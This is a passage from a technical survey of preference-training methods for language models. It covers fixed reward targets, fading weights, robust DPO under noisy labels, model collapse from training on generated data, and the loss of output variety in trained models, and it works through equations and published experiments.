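$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_\theta(x,y_h) - \tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_\theta(x,y_m) + \tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

With the paper's setting of $c = 2$, the targets are 0.5 for demonstrations and −0.5 for samples. The last term, averaged over both kinds of answer, penalizes any change from the previous round's model $\pi_t$.

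SPIN's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward widens, so no finite gap satisfies it. Under the new loss, the pull on a demonstration disappears when its reward reaches 0.5 and reverses beyond that. To find the best reward for a particular answer, leave out the last term and let $a$ and $b$ be the answer's probabilities under the demonstrators and the current model. The answer contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}a(s - \tfrac{1}{c})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b(s + \tfrac{1}{c})^2$ to the loss, which is lowest at

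$$s^* = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The new loss's ideal score always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$, whereas SPIN's, $\log(a/b)$, has no limit. Suppose the demonstrators give one answer three times as often as the model does, and another, in a style the model hardly ever uses, 100 million times as often. SPIN's ideal scores are 1.1 and 18.4, so the second answer requires 17 times as much change. With the new loss, the ideal scores are 0.25 and 0.5.

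The targets may matter less than this suggests. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the probabilities, and Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. A reward of 0.5 would then require a log ratio of 500, an enormous change for an answer of a few hundred tokens. The penalty on change is much stricter. At the published $\zeta$ of 0.001, the loss for a demonstration considered alone is lowest at a log ratio of about 1, where the demonstration is 2.7 times as probable as before. Removing the penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 1.9 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by less than 0.4 points on each of three other tests.

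Squared losses also have a weakness. If training on the other pairs keeps lowering a poor demonstration's reward, the reward moves further from its target and the demonstration's weight in the gradient grows without limit. In SPIN, a pair's weight can't exceed 1.

Training was certainly steadier. The size of the gradient stayed between about 10 and 100, without the collapse seen under SPIN. Scores after three rounds were higher too:

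| Model and test | Start | SFT | SPIN | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of four tests | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B, average of four tests | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of four tests | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.67 | 86.31 | 88.55 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.36 | 36.94 | 39.13 | 40.44 |

The average score on the four tests rose least for Qwen3-14B, the model most likely to give better answers than those in UltraChat, although its high starting score also left less room for improvement.

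Like T-SPIN and SPACE, the new loss makes training steadier, but its optimum is still the demonstrators' distribution, as the imitation-learning proof implies. When $a = b$ for every answer, every ideal reward is 0, so the loss doesn't push the model to change. In the three-answer example, the ideal reward is higher for the answer of quality 5 (0.36) than for the answer of quality 8 (−0.28).

### Weights that fade during training

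A developer could also rely on human answers early in training and less later on. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, do something similar with solutions known to be correct. Their method, GraphDPO, samples several answers to each prompt, has a program grade them, and trains the model to prefer each answer to all those with lower grades. A verified solution, with implicit reward $s_*$, adds the term

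$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -s_* + \log\Big(e^{s_*} + \sum_{k \in W} e^{s_k}\Big),$$

where $W$ is the set of sampled answers with lower grades than the solution. The weight on this term falls in a straight line over the course of training, from 2.5 to 1.0 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The high starting weight compensates for the shortage of correct samples early on. By the end, the verified solution counts as much as any other answer, but its weight never reaches zero.

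The schedule depends on how long training has run, not on how good the model has become. But the term also shrinks by itself on prompts the model has learned to solve. If all the rewards are equal, the pull towards the solution is $m/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of worse samples. That is 0.875 for seven worse samples, 0.5 for one, and zero if every sample is correct. SPIN would still treat those correct samples as rejected.

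With two samples per prompt, the verified solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.78% to 91.81%. With eight, they raised it only from 92.42% to 92.75%, which is within the usual variation between runs. The model's own correct answers had made the solutions nearly redundant. The published runs use different starting weights but always let the weight decline, so they don't show whether a declining weight works better than a constant one.

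The schedule would not suit unverified human text as it stands. With GraphDPO, a developer can tell which samples are worse than the solution. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to rank the demonstration above every sample, which is the authorship shortcut again, and a final weight of 1.0 would keep pulling the model towards demonstrations worse than its own answers. The weight would need to fall to zero, and sooner on easy prompts than on hard ones. Training would then need another signal, which GraphDPO's graded samples provide but SPIN lacks.

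Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test noisy human preferences. They also wrapped the reference solutions to the mathematics problems in the model's own reasoning format, which they say may have inflated the benefit. Ordinary human answers would be less familiar to the model.

### Treating inversions as random errors

Methods for noisy labels start from an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$. Let $L(y_w, y_l)$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $L(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the labels swapped. *Label smoothing*, also called conservative DPO, mixes the two:

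$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w).$$

This loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ of being better, so the model never becomes certain of a label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

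If $A$ is the loss with the true label and $B$ the loss with the wrong one, the average of the numerator over random errors is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)A.$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $A$, so on average the model trains as if every label were right. The correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every pair's weight, including mislabeled pairs, and works because correctly labeled pairs outnumber them. It needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, or 25 times as much at an error rate of 40%.

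Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and swapped 40% of the labels at random. On a scale where a fully positive review scores 1, robust DPO scored 0.99, as good as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing scored 0.83.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero. Inversion rates can easily exceed 50%, and they rise as the model improves, so an $\varepsilon$ that was right in one round will be too low in the next.

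Even when the overall inversion rate is below 50%, inversions concentrate on the prompts where the model is strong. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 70% of their pairs inverted, and half are hard, with 10% inverted. The overall rate is 40%. The earlier formula, $1-2p$, gives ordinary DPO a push towards quality of −0.4 on the easy prompts and 0.8 on the hard ones at the start of a round. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 40\%$ multiplies both by five, to −2 and 4. The average push is now 1, as it would be with perfect labels, but the model gets worse at easy prompts five times as fast. The push towards human style also grows fivefold.

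Estimating $\varepsilon$ from the data wouldn't work either. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, testing each value on pairs left out of training. If authorship determines every label, a model that recognizes human text will predict the held-out labels perfectly, so cross-validation will favour an $\varepsilon$ near zero. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) points out that *ROPO* doesn't need the error rate, but it also relies on errors being random.

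*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* uses a more flexible model of errors, with a different error rate for each pair and each direction of error. This doesn't solve the problem with authorship labels. They always favor the demonstration, so they are right whenever the demonstration is better and wrong whenever the sample is better. Because the label is the same in both cases, a loss cannot infer the true order from it. The paper's method learns weights that keep the model's preferences stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back, but a model that always prefers human text would easily pass that check.

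*PORT* (2026) lists other methods, which limit the influence of outlying pairs. They could help while inversions are rare, but once the model's answers are better than most of its demonstrations, the correct pairs are the outliers, and these methods would limit their influence instead.

### What each method needs to know

Of the four approaches, only the fading weight comes with a way past the ceiling, and that comes from grading the model's own answers.

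| Method | What the developer must know | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored Preference Optimization | Whether the chosen answers are better or worse than the model's usual ones | APO-down stops the pull towards weak answers but supplies no better ones |
| Fixed reward targets | Nothing about quality | Unchanged, though training is steadier |
| Fading weight | Which solutions are correct, and how good each sample is | Removed by the grading rather than the fading |
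| Label smoothing and robust DPO | The rate of random errors, which must be below 50% | Unchanged if authorship sets the labels |

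## Human text as a safeguard against model collapse

If a model writes better answers than people do, a developer could drop the demonstrations and train on the model's own best answers. The usual objection runs as follows:

1. A model trained repeatedly on its own output loses rare content, and later loses quality.
2. Human text in the training data prevents this.
3. So human text is worth keeping, even at some cost in quality.

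Researchers call the deterioration *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

### Refitting a model to its own samples

Collapse doesn't require text, or even a neural network. Take a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance $\sigma_0^2$, draw $n$ numbers from it, fit a new Gaussian to those numbers, draw $n$ numbers from that one, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

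$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\big] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_t^2\big] = \Big(\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

After five rounds, the expected variance has fallen by 41% if $n = 10$, 5% if $n = 100$, and 0.01% if $n = 50{,}000$.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero. To see how both can be true, suppose each round multiplied the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, but one round of each kind leaves only 75% of the variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance in a typical run shrinks. The number of rounds before the variance collapses grows roughly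 in proportion to $n$.

Rare content can disappear much sooner. Suppose each round re-estimates how often every word occurs, using only text sampled from the previous round's estimates. A word that does not appear in one round's sample gets a probability of zero and never returns. According to the analysis by Suresh and colleagues, a rare word that occurred $c$ times in a large original text survives $k$ rounds with probability of about $1 - e^{-c\,g_k}$, where $g_1 = 1$ and $g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$.

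| Original occurrences | Still present after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% | 9% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 32% |

Five rounds therefore remove most of the words that occurred only once, even from a dataset so large that its overall variance would hardly change.

### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this up to generation 9. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text were 20 to 28 points worse, but still better than the model before fine-tuning. Given a passage about English church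 towers, generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The decline was minor when the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training and trained for ten epochs instead of five.

Part of the damage probably came from generating the text with beam search, which tends to leave out rare content even when the model has learned it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, and beam search adds a bias of this kind in every generation.

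In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned a different assumption, that each generation's data replaces everything before it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each model's stories, the error on real test stories rose from generation to generation. When they added the new stories to the original ones and all earlier batches, the error stayed level or fell. This was only partly due to the larger dataset, since models trained on equally large amounts of purely generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

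They also worked out the error exactly for linear regression. Relative to the error of a first model trained on real data, the error of the $n$-th model is

$$n \;\text{ if data are replaced}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64 \;\text{ if they accumulate}.$$

In the $i$-th round, the new batch makes up $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error.

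| Training data | 5th model | 50th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch only | 5.0 | 50.0 | infinite |
| Generated data only, with larger batches each round | 2.3 | 4.5 | infinite |
| Original data and all generated batches | 1.46 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar result for the variance of a refitted Gaussian. If new samples replace the old ones, the batches must grow faster than linearly to keep the variance from vanishing, but steadily adding new samples to the old ones is enough.

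In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline and kept the main differences between faces, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

### The dispute over the term

An error that levels off at 64% above its starting point counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error compared with real data, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance, and the loss of rare content. The paper describes an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it reported a collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same curve showed that collapse had been avoided.

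Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so this isn't a neutral assessment. But the point about definitions is sound, and it also applies to the best-known experiment, which used OPT-125m. Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity in that experiment rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The loss was real, but it didn't keep growing. They conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in pretraining, because nobody deletes the old data, and that some rare content will probably be lost, though nobody knows how much. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

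### How much text to keep, and whose

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse, according to current evidence. A simple calculation shows why a small share helps so little. Suppose that each round estimates an average from equally many human samples and samples from the previous model, and gives the human samples a total weight of $w$. After many rounds, the squared error, relative to using one batch of human samples alone, is

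$$\frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2} \;\text{ with new human samples each round}, \qquad 1 + \frac{(1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2} \;\text{ with the same ones}.$$

| Weight on human samples | New human samples each round | Same human samples each round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.32 | 5.26 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 62% | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When each round of training adds new human samples, the best weight on them is about 62%, because the model's samples carry information from earlier human batches. When every round reuses the same human samples, the model's output adds only noise. Training on a fixed set of demonstrations is similar to reusing the same samples.

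Both formulas, like nearly all research on collapse, measure error as distance from the real data, which treats the human average as the truth. That makes sense for facts about the world or the range of English prose, but much less sense when the model would have written better answers than people did. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the model averages 6.5 and the demonstrations 5.0, so this measure counts the model's whole advantage as error. If each round trained the model on 10% demonstrations and 90% unselected samples of its own, the human text would prevent collapse by gradually pulling the model's average down toward that of the demonstrations, to 6.09 after three rounds and 5.18 after twenty.

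The retained text doesn't have to be human-written. The "real" data that stopped the decline in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other, and concludes that collapse comes from unstable sources rather than from synthetic data as such. A model trained only on another model's output need not collapse if that other model is stable. This qualifies the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that collapse is inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data.

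If a share $a$ of every round's data comes from an unchanging source that gives some answer with probability $q$, that answer makes up at least $aq$ of the data, however rare it becomes in the model's own samples. At $a = 10\%$, the answer can become ten times rarer than it is in the source, but with enough data it can't vanish. Samples saved from the original model would preserve rare answers as well as human demonstrations would, except that they can't contain answers the original model couldn't produce.

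### Selection instead of human text

A judge that selects among the model's answers can also prevent collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good it has to be. Let $p$ be the share of generated labels that are wrong, and suppose the judge keeps a share $\phi$ of the right ones and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Right labels remain the majority if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means

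$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

In an idealized two-class problem with unlimited data, a judge filters the training labels, keeping 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The trained model is then perfectly accurate if fewer than 80% of the labels were wrong before filtering, and always wrong if more than 80% were.

They tested the idea on a small transformer that computed the eigenvalues of matrices to within 1% about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a news dataset and had it summarize all the articles. Training on the best eighth of its summaries gave a higher ROUGE-1 score than training on every human summary in the dataset. However, the judge had picked those summaries by their ROUGE-1 similarity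 to the human ones, so the selection still required human text.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a judge model rated most realistic. It reached an error score of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the judge had been shown all 60,000, so real data again came in through the judge. Their theory for linear regression predicts that the retrained model will end up matching the judge's own estimate, so if the judge is biased, early gains level off or reverse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in post-training with a reward model as the judge, when every round used the same amount of generated data. Increasing the amount each round usually helped.

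Selection has its own way of losing rare content. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show that if people choose among very many samples in each round, then after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the optimum of preference training with $\beta = 1/t$. If two answers start out equally common and one has half a point more reward, that answer is 148 times as common as the other after ten rounds. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so losing the lower-reward answers is harmless where the judge is right and those answers have no other value. When the researchers selected generated images by a classifier's confidence, which wasn't meant to favour any kind of object, some of the ten kinds became much more common than others. Mixing in real images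 kept the proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose.

Keeping weak text in the training data also lowers quality less when a judge selects the model's samples. In the three-answer example, suppose a perfect judge picks the better of two model samples for 90% of each round's training data, and demonstrations make up the other 10%. The average settles at 7.68, compared with 8 without the demonstrations.

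*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest result in favour of weak human answers. Its method keeps the model's correct answers and asks an outside source, such as people, only about the prompts on which the model fails. The paper proves that the model eventually answers almost every prompt correctly, even if only a small share $\beta$ of the outside answers is right. With $\beta = 10\%$, the bound guarantees 95% accuracy after 58 rounds. But the proof assumes that correctness can be checked reliably and that the source gets a share $\beta$ right on *any* set of prompts, including the hardest ones left over. A fixed set of demonstrations can't meet the second condition, because a wrong demonstration for a leftover prompt will still be wrong in the next round. Somebody has to write new answers for those prompts.

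### A few rounds of preference training

SPIN uses the model's samples as rejected responses, so it avoids the loop that causes collapse, in which a model learns to imitate its own output. Repairs such as relabelling and judged DPO do risk collapse, because they make the model's own answers the chosen responses.

Whether three to five such rounds are enough to do harm depends on what counts as $n$, the number of samples. A run might use 50,000 prompts, and the Gaussian example suggests almost no loss for features that appear in every answer, such as tone or spelling. But a fact or an unusual approach that fits only one prompt may have just one or two samples in which to appear. Only the early stage of collapse is therefore a realistic worry.

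A pretrained model should also forget more slowly than the word-count example does. In that example, an answer missing from the samples gets a probability of zero, but fine-tuning usually leaves it with some probability. The OPT-125m experiment shows that starting from a pretrained model isn't complete protection, though that model was tiny and nobody selected its output. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes a loop in which each generation restarts from the same base model from one in which each generation inherits its predecessor's weights, so that changes to the weights can also add up. SPIN and most iterative DPO inherit the weights.

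DPO also has an anchor, the reference policy. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout, training continues to penalize movement away from it. Many methods replace the reference in each round, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that iterative DPO can then become unstable, especially with noisy preferences. This instability is often over-optimization, in which the model learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly prefers. Adding weak demonstrations wouldn't correct the judge's mistakes.

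Selection can only choose among the answers the model produces. If the model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will include it only 1.6% of the time. A person may have written that answer, which is a good reason to show the judge human demonstrations even when most are worse than the model's answers. This reason would hold even if collapse never happened.

### Keeping human text without preferring it

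The experiments on collapse support keeping some stable outside text in the data, but not labelling it as preferred. Those that retain real data train the model to imitate it, and none pairs a human answer with a better model answer and marks the human one as preferred. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explicitly left the kind of human filtering used in preference training for later work.

Labelling text by who wrote it would prevent collapse in theory, but SPIN, which uses this label, has the same optimum as SFT, which doesn't, so the label adds no protection. It can also do harm. In translation experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, always preferring the human reference made a model worse, whereas SFT on the same references left it about as good as before. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can bring the variety of a model's outputs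 closer to that of its training data, whether the outputs were too uniform or too varied to begin with.

A developer can therefore keep demonstrations in an SFT term with a modest weight, enter them as candidates that the judge may reject, or use them to check the judge. Screening the SFT demonstrations for quality would prevent most of the harm from training on them. But a strict screen would also remove unusual answers that the judge undervalues, which are part of the rare content that the human text was meant to preserve.

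## Human text as a source of variety

Model collapse develops over repeated rounds of training, but a model can also lose variety in a single round. People's answers to the same question tend to vary more than samples from a single model. A developer who discards the weaker human demonstrations may therefore lose ideas that the model seldom produces.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a village school asks how it could raise money, and ten people answer. Their answers average 6 out of 10, and none scores above 7. Two people suggest a cake sale and two suggest a sponsored run. The other six each suggest something different, such as renting out the hall or auctioning an hour of the head teacher's time, so there are eight ideas in total. A model then answers ten times. Each answer scores 8, but seven suggest the cake sale and three suggest the run, so there are only two ideas.

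A judge that scores answers one at a time prefers the model's answer in every pair. If the developer relabels the pairs to match, all ten human answers become rejected responses. The average score of the chosen responses rises from 6 to 8, but they lose six ideas. None of the scores reflects this loss, because the number of ideas can only be counted across the whole set.

A head teacher who wants one good answer is better off with the model, but a committee collecting proposals may be better off with the human answers. If the committee counts each idea once, at its average score, the human answers total about 48 points and the model's 16. If a thousand schools ask the same model, most of them will hold the same event, a cake sale.

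*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares product ideas from people and from GPT-4, rated for novelty and for how likely customers were to buy the product. People and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the median on both. GPT-4 produced more ideas that were appealing but familiar, while people produced more that were novel but unappealing. Much of the extra variety in the human ideas therefore came from products that few customers wanted, though someone might still improve them.

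### Measuring sameness

Researchers use *homogenization* for several kinds of sameness, which need different comparisons:

| Whose answers are alike | What to compare | A suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| One model's | Repeated samples for one prompt | Number of distinct ideas |
| Different models' | Two models' answers to one prompt | Average embedding similarity |
| Different users' | Texts that people wrote with a model's help | Similarity of each text to the average of the others |

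An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

Counting ideas requires a person or a model to group the answers first. A plain count gives an idea that appears once as much importance as one that appears ninety times, so some researchers use the *effective number* of ideas,

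$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$. In the school example this is 7.6 for the people and 1.8 for the model.

The share of distinct n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) takes less compute to measure, but it measures wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 through its training. One version learned to tell similar stories in more varied words. A normalized count of distinct n-grams in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

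Embeddings can also miss a lack of variety. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between essays was almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Most of the distance in meaning probably comes from the range of topics, in which case it would hardly change even if every model essay on a given topic made the same argument.

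### Models compared with people

The best-known measurements are by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

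*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues selected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't fully explain the similarity.

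They also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) avoided that problem by using Reddit stories from 2014 to 2024. For each of 44 prompts, they took two human stories with at least 100 upvotes, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither author was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. Given one story, an automatic judge then picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. Its choices matched those of human readers 82% of the time.

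When one of the two stories came from the same source as the first, the judge chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models, but only 30.8% of the time for people. A figure below 50% means that a human story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. The models seem to write something close to an average human story. Reddit readers had voted for the human stories, so the variety in those stories can't have come mainly from bad writing.

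The evidence on users comes from experiments on writing with AI help. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recounts an early one by Doshi and Hauser, which found that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), Dong and Yakura tested whether it matters what the AI contributes. They asked 644 people for metaphors about experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone, some received five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and others thought of a metaphor themselves and received suggestions only for explaining it. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the centre of the others, so lower numbers mean more variety.

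| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied them, but stayed about as varied as before when it supplied only the explanations. The explanations became more similar in style.

### How training narrows the answers

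Researchers noticed early that preference training might reduce variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were less varied in content.

Raters' preference for typical text offers one explanation. If scores include the bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that Zhang and colleagues estimated, the best policy under preference training becomes

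$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If $\alpha = \beta$, then $\gamma = 2$, and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. If $\beta$ is only a fifth of $\alpha$, the first joke gets 98.5%. The bias acts as a tie-breaker, and it matters most where many answers are equally good. (The published estimates of $\alpha$ don't fit directly into this formula, because they use log-probabilities averaged per token.)

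Typicality can't be the whole cause, because models also lose variety before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and measured the average embedding distance between them on 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
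|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Two models wrote Think's SFT answers. Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, and Instruct lost less variety during SFT. But its training started from Think's SFT model, which complicates the comparison. On creative writing, both final versions beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less varied, which the judge's scores didn't reflect, as in the school example.

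These results suggest that replacing the human answers in a dataset with one strong model's answers has a hidden drawback, a loss of variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that human fine-tuning data had a semantic diversity of 0.971, compared with 0.951 for synthetic data, and that it made little difference which model generated the synthetic data. But none of these experiments compares models trained on human demonstrations with models trained on better but more uniform answers to the same prompts.

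### Ways to keep human text unranked

The developer can add an SFT term that trains on the demonstrations with a small weight, and leave them out of the preference pairs. In the school example, suppose 10% of the SFT answers are human and the rest are the model's. A model that matched this mixture would average 7.8 instead of 8, and 6% of its answers would contain one of the six missing ideas. A user who asked ten times would have a 46% chance of seeing at least one of those ideas.

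Most datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, so a model would have to learn this variety from related prompts. Some evidence suggests that it can. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on sets of about 200,000 machine-written stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The more topics the set covered, the more varied the model's own stories were. But nobody seems to have tested a small SFT term on demonstrations that are worse than the model's answers.

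Each training answer can begin with a tag that rates its quality, and the user's prompt can then ask for the highest rating. This lets the model learn from weak text without being trained to produce it by default. But quality and variety may be linked. In the school example, every answer tagged 8 proposes a cake sale or a run, so asking for an 8 would produce only those two ideas.

Content tags might avoid this. Springer and colleagues labelled passages of pretraining text with their topic, setting, characters and so on. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write answers that fit the tags, but the loss ignored the tags, so the model's choice of tags stayed as varied as before. At 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of its stories' features was 8.30, compared with 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.56 for a base model. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with ordinary SFT. Adding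 tags only during fine-tuning helped little, so the method is impractical for a developer who starts from somebody else's pretrained model. Combining content tags with quality tags might let a model write up a person's idea to the model's own standard, but this has not been tested.

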